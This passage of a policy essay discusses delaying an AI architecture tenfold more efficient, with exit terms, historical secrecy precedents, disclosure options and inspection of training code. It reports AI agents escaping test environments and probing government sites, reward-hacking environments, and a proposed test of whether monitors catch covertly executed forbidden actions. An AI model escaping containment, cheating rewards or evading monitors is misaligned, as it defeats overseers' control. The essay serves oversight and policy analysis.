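In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that was to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The second pause had the same weakness as the first, because its end depended on officials finishing a document and waiting researchers could do nothing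 to speed them up.

A drafter of an AI agreement should avoid ending a delay when a committee adopts a policy, because that gives the company a reason to lobby the committee. If the delay ends when the company's models pass a test, the company has a reason to work on the problem being tested.

### Mirror life

Biologists called for restraint on mirror life at a much earlier stage, before anyone could build it. Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize such an organism, and that it might spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They thought its creation was at least a decade away.

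Scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The recommendation had no end date, and they named nobody to judge the evidence. Research could continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which might make useful drugs. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium that year, but the restraint was still voluntary at the end of 2025.

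Restraint on mirror bacteria is much easier because no company is selling them. Biologists can also describe precisely what they don't want anyone to make and list the steps that lead to it. Nobody can do that for an architecture that nobody has thought of. An agreement can define it only by its effects, and by the time someone measures those, somebody owns a valuable discovery. Drafters of a delay agreement therefore mostly can't act at the early stage, when restraint requires the least sacrifice.

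### The company pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses were short, and most of them ended when the company decided that its safeguards were good enough. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, while engineers attacked and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no set end date, until smaller runs gave more evidence that the model would behave.

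These improvements weren't enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out of a secure test environment again in September. OpenAI stopped training its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again. It later said this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. Eleven days may have been enough, but outsiders couldn't check the condition for resuming, which was the company's own confidence.

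OpenAI also postponed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic has given more detail about its exit terms. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practices) for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A flagged environment could return only after its owner fixed it and it passed a new review. Around the same time, the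 company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

When Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks that summer, it again brought them back in stages. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Releasing the safe parts first keeps one difficult case from delaying the rest. But reviewers can misapply even good criteria. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

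In November, Anthropic announced a delay that combined a minimum period with a condition. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had", so pretraining would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would postpone it further if necessary. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but neither commenter could check whether the pause was real.

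### How much time the pauses gained

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous AI by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland explains that this assumes research continues during the delay, and he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The assumption matters a lot because if Anthropic's researchers spend the six weeks finding better methods, the postponed run starts late but uses everything they found.

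The group expects more from Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. If this wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland's estimates of the resulting slowdown are about two months and three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he calls the estimates highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so low estimates suit its argument. But even without its model, it is clear that recurring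 waits add up in a way that a single late start mostly doesn't.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. He was talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much it changes when dangerous AI arrives. Both could be right, because a company can give up a large part of its lead and barely change that date.

A delay on a new architecture would also let most research continue, so a 90-day hold might postpone dangerous AI by much less than 90 days. Dean and Larsen think their cap on research computing might gain a year, but that even this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. A delay on a single architecture has a more limited aim, which is to leave time for a set of safety tests.

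### Exit terms for a tenfold architecture

Suppose a company's largest model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and its engineers find an architecture projected to be ten times as efficient. The company's contract with the auditor lets it train models of up to 10^24 FLOP with the new design during the delay. A thousand H100s could do that in about a month, assuming the usual 40% utilization. The resulting model would match an old-style model trained with 10^25 FLOP, strong enough to be worth testing but well behind the company's best. Training two smaller models, at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, would add about three days.

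The auditor compares each new model with an old-style model trained with ten times as much computation, so that the two are about equally capable. If the new results bring the projected multiplier below ten, the delay ends at once. Otherwise, the auditor puts both models in the same tempting situations and counts how often each misbehaves. It also instructs both to carry out forbidden actions secretly and records how many of these actions the company's monitors catch.

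The new design passes if it does no more than five percentage points worse than the old one on either test. The number of trials has to be large enough for such a small difference to mean something. If monitors catch 90% of the forbidden actions by both designs, the standard error of the measured difference over n trials of each is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 100 trials this comes to 4.2 percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 trials it is 1.3 points, so a five-point gap probably reflects a real difference.

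A company can meet a relative standard like this one because the new design only has to be about as safe as the old. The standard is weak for the same reason, since existing models misbehave too. People who think today's models are already too dangerous to build on would want an absolute standard, and would have to accept that the delay might last years.

The timetable could look like this:

| Day | What happens |
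|---|---|
| 0 | The company reports the architecture, and the delay begins. |
| 45 | The company hands over the test models. Each day it is late moves the later dates back by a day. |
| 90 | The auditor rules. A pass ends the delay. After a fail, the auditor gives its reasons in writing and extends the delay by 45 days. |
| 135 | The auditor rules on improved models or monitors. Another fail brings a last extension of 45 days. |
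| 180 | The delay ends whatever the results, and the auditor publishes any test that the architecture still fails. |

The auditor alone decides whether the company passes, because the company benefits from passing and its rivals benefit if it fails. Giving the rivals a vote would also make the antitrust problem worse.

The auditor might also miss a deadline because it was short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit. If the delay ended whenever the auditor failed to rule, the company would benefit from an overworked auditor. If the delay instead continued indefinitely, the auditor could block the architecture without giving a reason. OpenAI has a similar rule in its monitoring system: if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That works because pausing one job for a few hours disrupts far less than delaying an architecture,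 so the contract should limit how long a missing ruling can prolong the delay. If the auditor hasn't ruled by day 90, the delay continues for 45 days and the decision passes to a second auditor named in the contract. If that auditor hasn't ruled by day 135, the delay ends.

The final date is the most questionable term because it lets a company use an architecture that has failed three rounds of tests, including a last round before day 180. But companies are unlikely to sign a voluntary contract without a final date, and by Scher and colleagues' estimate, a six-month delay would use up roughly the whole American lead over China. By the final date, the government would have the failed test results and could impose a longer delay by law. The delay would also end early if an outsider started using the architecture.

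If the design passed the tests, the company would have to phase it in to limit overhang, instead of going straight to its largest possible run. It would start with a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor would repeat the tests on the resulting model before any larger run.

Under a treaty meant to last for decades, the ban should instead continue if governments can't agree about an architecture, because they signed the treaty out of fear of an irreversible mistake. To keep a ban from becoming permanent through neglect, they could require the treaty's technical body to respond in writing within a year to every application to use a new method, and to reconsider each refusal every two years.

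## Deciding who may know about the discovery

While a delay lasts, a few people know how to train a model for a tenth of the usual price. The discoverer can keep the design to itself, share it with a body that others trust, such as an auditor or a government agency, or publish it.

If the discoverer keeps the architecture secret, rivals can't copy it, though they may find it themselves. But only the discoverer's own staff can then study its dangers, and inspectors elsewhere don't know what to look for. If the discoverer shares the design with a trusted body, that body can bring in some outside researchers and can recognize the design if another company starts using it, but each of its employees could leak it. Publication lets all safety researchers study the architecture and all inspectors recognize it, but also gives the design to people who haven't signed the agreement to delay its use.

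A company has good reason to keep a new design secret at first, because it cannot take the design back after publishing it. This assumes that the secret holds and that enough people can still judge the danger.

### The fission papers

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted physicists to keep their results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

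By mid-March Fermi and Szilard's experiments suggested that each split released about two neutrons. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the journal *Physical Review* held their papers. On March 31 Szilard's friends cabled the Paris group of Frédéric Joliot to propose a general rule. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

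Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. He also feared that others would publish first and that his group would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and he doubted that every laboratory would obey it. He had also heard of an American news release about neutrons from uranium, though it concerned a different and harmless effect. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), instead attributes his refusal to a letter sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. In both accounts, Joliot believed the Americans had already broken their own proposed silence.

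Leo Szilard's plan to keep fission results secret failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, refused to take part. Joliot's group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on April 22, 1939. Physicists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about it, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government.

The second attempt went better because the war had begun. In early 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so ordinary graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are less sure, since German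 army officials apparently knew that very pure graphite would work but thought it too expensive.

That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee read any paper on fission before they printed it. He promised authors that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates. The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. But it started slightly too late to stop *Physical Review* from printing the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, on June 15. The two Berkeley physicists who wrote the paper hadn't seen its connection to fission.

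The missing papers were themselves evidence of secret work. TIME reported the voluntary censorship and noted that *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded, without help from a spy, that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb.

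An AI company would reveal less by going silent, because the leading companies already publish little about their designs. But Joliot's reasons for refusing apply more strongly to a company with billions of dollars at stake. Companies have to promise to keep quiet before the discovery, when none of them has a result to lose.

### Secrecy by law

In 1946, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb wrote a textbook on fission using Smyth's history and published research. They wrote that any physicist in the world could have done the same, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. Security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and officials persuaded the authors to drop the part on implosion, then one of the most sensitive subjects, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

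Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are "restricted data" unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government interprets the law as covering even ideas that a private citizen works out at home.

The government tested that reading in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified documents and interviews. In March, Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He wrote that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

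The ban lasted six months. While the case went through the courts, a researcher found a report containing weapons data on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, described much the same ideas as Morland in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a citizen's own ideas as secret. The lawsuit also made it public that the government considered Morland's account worth suppressing.

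A similar law for AI could make every architecture above the tenfold threshold secret from the moment of discovery, including those found by students and small companies that no contract covers. But while a physicist knows when he is designing a bomb, nobody knows an architecture's efficiency multiplier until someone has tested it at several sizes. A student who described a promising idea on a blog might therefore break the law before anyone knew how efficient it was.

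The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 avoids this problem by taking effect only after someone applies for a patent. Defense agencies review new applications, and if one thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. It can also prohibit using the invention, since selling or operating it may show others how it works. Inventors can claim compensation. In recent years, more than 6,000 orders have been in force at a time.

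Google patented the transformer, so officials could in principle have ordered it kept secret, though they had little reason to in 2017. After such an order, companies would stop applying for patents on their best architectures and protect them as trade secrets instead.

Both laws also differ from a delay because they let the government use the information they keep secret. The United States built thousands of nuclear weapons with its restricted data. If a law only kept an architecture secret, the government and its contractors could use it at full scale during the secrecy period.

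### The bird flu papers

By late 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. That year two laboratories made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread on its own. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin put an altered H5 protein on the much milder virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

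In December the National Security Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed the request on to the authors and editors. It could not compel them, but they were willing to cooperate if scientists with a good reason could still get the details. Health officials in countries with infected poultry, for example, wanted to know which mutations to watch for.

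Nobody managed to set up such a system. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and then trust all of them not to pass the details on. Many people knew the results anyway, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September and both papers had gone to reviewers.

On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers began the pause on this kind of experiment to give governments time to discuss it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favored publishing both papers in full after a further delay. In late March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both teams had explained their results better, including that Fouchier's ferrets didn't die when they caught the virus through the air. The board also gave weight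 to the benefit for surveillance.

The Dutch government then told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* counted as exporting dual-use technology, so he needed a licence. He applied under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. His institution challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

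The board delayed the papers by about half a year, as long as the delay in the contract described above, and used the time to reach a better-informed decision. Redaction failed because the board proposed it before anyone had worked out who would get the missing details. The drafters of an AI agreement should list those people, or at least choose someone to keep the list, before a discovery. Redaction would also be harder for an architecture. A virologist can report that a virus spreads between ferrets and leave out the mutations, but a paper that reports a more efficient architecture and leaves out the design only encourages others to look for it.

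### Can a mathematical method stay secret?

Cryptography is a closer comparison because its discoveries are also methods that fit on a few pages. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realized that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. The recipient publishes the product of two large prime numbers, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the primes, which are needed to unscramble it. Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a key. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. By then academics had found the same methods independently, and secure communication on the internet depended on them.

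Around 1974, IBM engineers found that they could attack many ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracking that difference through each stage of the cipher. They designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted, to resist this attack. At the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), they told nobody why they had chosen the numbers in the cipher's tables. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack, which they called differential cryptanalysis, and published it in 1990.

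| Method | Found in secret | Published by others | Years the secret lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| Encryption with two primes | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Public agreement on a key | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

IBM's secret lasted even though anyone could examine the cipher and outsiders suspected that its tables hid something. But few people outside government studied how to attack ciphers in the 1970s, whereas far more people are now looking for better AI architectures, and the reward for finding one is very large.

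A simple calculation gives an idea of how long an architecture might stay secret. If each of n rivals has a chance p of finding it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that none has found it after t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If each of five rivals has a 10% chance per year of finding the architecture, the secret has a 77% chance of lasting six months and a 7% chance of lasting five years. If each rival's annual chance is 50%, the six-month figure drops to 18%. Nobody knows the real annual chance, but secrecy is much better suited to a delay of months than to one of decades.

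The American government has also tried to review cryptography research done outside it. In 1978 it put secrecy orders on two cipher inventions, one by a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and lifted both within months after protests. The NSA then negotiated with the universities, and in 1981 a study group recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Many did, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The reviewers could delay a cooperative author, but they couldn't stop other people from publishing a copy they already had. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the agency's request, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

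AI companies faced the same choice in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. Unlike Anthropic in July, they are not publishing their methods, nor are they saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

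Attackers can learn from the statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that the newest standards don't have them, but not how the weaknesses work. The companies had to reveal that much so that people would switch to those standards. The companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. A new AI architecture doesn't require the public to install a replacement, so there is less reason to announce it early.

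Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other while testing unreleased models. The statement does not specify whether they found the same ones. If rival companies give similar AI systems similar problems, they may make the same discoveries at about the same time, which would make p in the formula above higher than it was for the cryptographers of the 1970s.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked the companies to pause such research.

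Goldwasser's argument is stronger for cryptography than for AI. Finding a weakness in a cipher helps defenders because they can then replace the cipher, whereas a more efficient architecture makes people safer only if someone uses or studies it for that purpose.

### What AI companies publish

AI researchers used to publish almost everything, and OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's published transformer. OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

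Two recent master's graduates had already trained their own copy of GPT-2 by August 2019, with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had withheld the trained model, but they could copy it because OpenAI had described the architecture in a paper. Looking back, GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Still, the episode shows that holding back a model gains only a few months if others know the design and can afford the training.

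Later secrecy had more to do with competition. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of its architecture, size or training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication. A DeepMind researcher said he couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. This embargo is similar in length to a delay agreement, but the company can still use the method, as it can with any trade secret.

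Other companies, including DeepSeek in China, still publish their designs. A company that lets people download its models can hardly avoid this, because users need the network's code to run the models. Under a delay agreement that relied on secrecy, such a company would have to keep any model with the new architecture on its own servers, or not build one.

Even evaluators learn only what the companies choose to tell them. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR prepared its report on the risks of frontier AI, published in May. Every question had to be clearly connected to the danger that a model might act against its makers' wishes. METR could not ask companies to describe their training in detail, but it could ask whether they used architectures that let a model think in "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read. All four companies answered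 that they didn't.

The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a few people at METR could see everything. When they could talk to more of their colleagues after the redactions, new considerations came up immediately. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions would probably miss a new architecture, because nobody would have known to ask about it.

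### Publishing everything

The AI Futures Project wants much more openness. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research in that scenario is public.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that companies do their research in special data centers that American and Chinese monitors oversee. The public could see almost all the code, algorithms and experiments, and anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models. The models' parameters and some of the training data would stay inside. To keep anyone from smuggling the parameters out, the data centers would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte a second.

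That limit slows the leak of a model far more than the leak of a design. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes and would need 23 days to get out even if it used the whole connection. A few hundred lines of code describing an architecture would need a fraction of a second.

The project considers two other ways to continue research. Under "filtered transparency", researchers could go home at night, but only redacted reports would leave the site. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would live on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The project also considers banning large-scale research, so there would be no new methods to leak. The table gives the project's very rough guesses of how much of the progress in methods would leak.

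| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% |

These shares cover all progress in methods, including better training data, which is bulky and would partly stay secret even under total transparency. An architecture is small enough to remember, so it would probably leak more easily than the average method under the first two arrangements. The project says it has no security experts, and its guesses may be far off, but it still estimates that nearly half the secrets would be lost if people were allowed to go home.

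The project nevertheless recommends total transparency, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than hidden projects. Governments would have to decide which architectures to allow, and at present the only experts with the necessary information work for the companies that would be regulated. If research were public, academics and rival companies could check every safety argument. Companies would also have less reason to look for risky new designs, such as models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, because competitors would see any advance immediately and share the gain in performance by the next day.

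This is a good argument about companies inside the agreement, but a project outside it would get every new architecture without having to discover it, so the plan relies on slowing the search for new methods as well. The project behind the plan also warns that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the idea.

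Cotra, who helped to write METR's report, likes the plan. She thinks it would make compliance with any agreed standard "almost trivial to verify", because outsiders could look for themselves. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the incentive to point out violations. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI.

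Publishing a more efficient architecture before governments control small clusters of chips would make a delay on its use harder to enforce. If the design were ten times more efficient, sixteen H100s could, by the earlier calculation, do in six months what used to take five years, and withdrawing the publication would not reverse this. Plan A includes chip monitoring in the same deal. Without such a deal, as in December 2026, publishing a discovery to help verify a delay would mostly make the delay easier to break.

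### Who should know during a six-month delay

A short delay among American companies requires neither complete secrecy nor publication. Most people who need to know about the architecture only need to know how much more efficient it is or how models built with it behave, and the company that discovered it can tell them that without revealing the design.

Suppose, as before, that a company tells its auditor about an architecture that is ten times more efficient and hands over test models by day 45. The auditor's technical staff need the design to check the efficiency multiplier and build tools that read the network's internal state. Outside researchers who put the models in tempting situations only need to be able to query them. A government agency needs the multiplier and the test results to decide whether legal thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP still make sense. An agency that also had the design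 might be tempted to use it or give it to a favored contractor.

The company's rivals should learn nothing during the delay. If they knew that an architecture ten times more efficient existed, they would know that searching for it was worth the money. An exchange of technical plans between competitors would also look bad to an antitrust court. The public would have to wait too, which is harder to defend because such a discovery might give a few people a great deal of power. The auditor should therefore publish the multiplier and all the test results when the delay ends, including those for an architecture that passed.

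Because every signatory reports to the same auditor, the auditor would also know if a second company found the same architecture. It couldn't tell either company about the other, but it could tell the government agency. Two reports within three months would suggest that companies outside the agreement were likely to find the architecture soon, and that extending the delay to keep it secret would be pointless.

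Researchers would also want credit. Szilard thought that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay, and Breit promised to print the original dates. A company can now establish the date of a discovery more easily. On the first day, its researchers write down the design, compute a hash of the document and give the hash to the auditor, who records the date. The hash reveals nothing about the design. If someone else publishes the design first, the researchers can release their document, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

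Governments in a treaty that limits computing couldn't keep the existence of a large discovery secret for long. If the head of the technical body in MIRI's draft treaty suddenly cut the limit on unapproved training tenfold, AI researchers could guess why. Governments could avoid this signal by lowering the limit gradually on a fixed schedule, ahead of ordinary progress, so that a moderate discovery would need no emergency change.

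## Checking laboratories that have declared their work

While a delay lasts, somebody has to check that no company is training a full-scale model with the new architecture. An auditor could read the code for every large training run, but that code contains much of what a company knows about building AI, and its rivals would pay a great deal to see it. If the company has been testing the new architecture on small networks, as the agreement allows, the same code probably contains that design too. A leak would then give rivals the architecture that the delay was meant to keep from them.

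Honest companies have this problem too, because they must account for all their large runs to prove that they haven't used a method, whereas one file could prove that they had.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the same dilemma between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. A state wants enough monitoring to be confident that its rival is complying, but that much monitoring may reveal enough to endanger the rival. If it does, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would rather stop arming. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to visit weapons sites and question officials, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

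In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that the dilemma is worst for technologies whose forbidden uses look like permitted ones and which are closely mixed with other things their owners want to hide. Both problems are serious for an architecture. From outside, a training run with the new design looks much like one with the old design, since it uses the same chips and buildings. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a ban on superintelligence has better prospects because a race to build it would be self-defeating. That reasoning doesn't apply to a more efficient architecture, which would help whoever used it first.

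Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed instruments to check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium without showing inspectors the readings. The instruments measured the radiation and displayed only a green or a red light. The container's owner had to be sure that they weren't storing secrets, while the inspector needed proof that they didn't always show green. The governments never put the instruments into use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the protection of sensitive information among the problems that nuclear and AI agreements share. It adds that states will probably accept less costly verification for AI, because they give AI security a lower priority.

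### Scher's catalogue

The fullest list of ways to check a restriction on AI methods comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, one of the writers of the draft treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering |
| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed attestations, tests for unexplained gains in capability |
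| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of the work that AI models do |
| Keeping methods and models from spreading | 3 | Better security for unpublished methods |

A declared organization is one that has made itself known to inspectors and accepted monitoring. Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last group, discourage or prevent violations but don't detect them, so they aren't verification in the usual sense.

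Scher wants to verify a ban on research, which is harder than verifying a delay that allows small tests. Inspectors enforcing a delay need to know which large training runs took place and which design each one used, but not what each researcher is thinking about.

### Reading the training code

Under Scher's proposal, anyone who trained a model on a monitored cluster would submit all the code, and inspectors would check it for new methods. The review is aimed at a group that develops a method on a small secret cluster and then needs a large one to make full use of it. Nearly all large clusters would be monitored, so the group would have to show inspectors the method or do without a large cluster. The review can't stop the group from training on its secret cluster.

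In this review, inspectors can either compare the code with a list of approved techniques or look for the delayed design itself. Using a list protects the secret well, because inspectors can reject anything unfamiliar without knowing the design, but it also blocks ordinary improvements, which companies would not accept. Looking for the design lets companies go on improving their other methods, but every inspector has to know the secret. In the contract described earlier, the auditor already has the design from the company that reported it, so a few of its staff could check the other companies for it without revealing what they were looking for.

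Scher gives no precedent for reviewing training code in this way, but gambling regulators do something similar. Slot machine makers submit their source code to Nevada's regulators, who then send inspectors to casinos to check that the machines run the approved version. Their job is easier because slot machine software changes far less often than the code at an AI company, which engineers edit all day.

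Because of that volume, Scher would also have an AI system read all production and research code at high-risk organizations, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only what bears on compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm, and human inspectors would look at the code only when the system raised an alarm. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security holes, and AI reviewers such as Claude Code Review are increasingly common. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered the right code every time. They would also have to trust the reviewing system, which might miss things, be tricked or even try to sabotage the check. A company's rivals would hardly trust a reviewer that the company had built itself, so a model that anyone can download and test would be a better choice, even if it were a few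 months behind the best.

### An inspection of one training run

Suppose a new architecture is ten times as efficient as the old one, and an agreement delays its use for six months. A company wants to train its next model with the old design. The run needs 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 14 weeks on 30,000 H100s at the usual 40% utilization.

Before the run starts, the company gives the auditor access to the code that defines the network, adjusts its parameters, splits text into tokens and loads the data. It also states the size of the network and the amount of text. With a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives

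6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

which matches the declared figure. Two or three of the auditor's engineers read the code in the company's building, on the company's computers, with an AI reviewer to help them.

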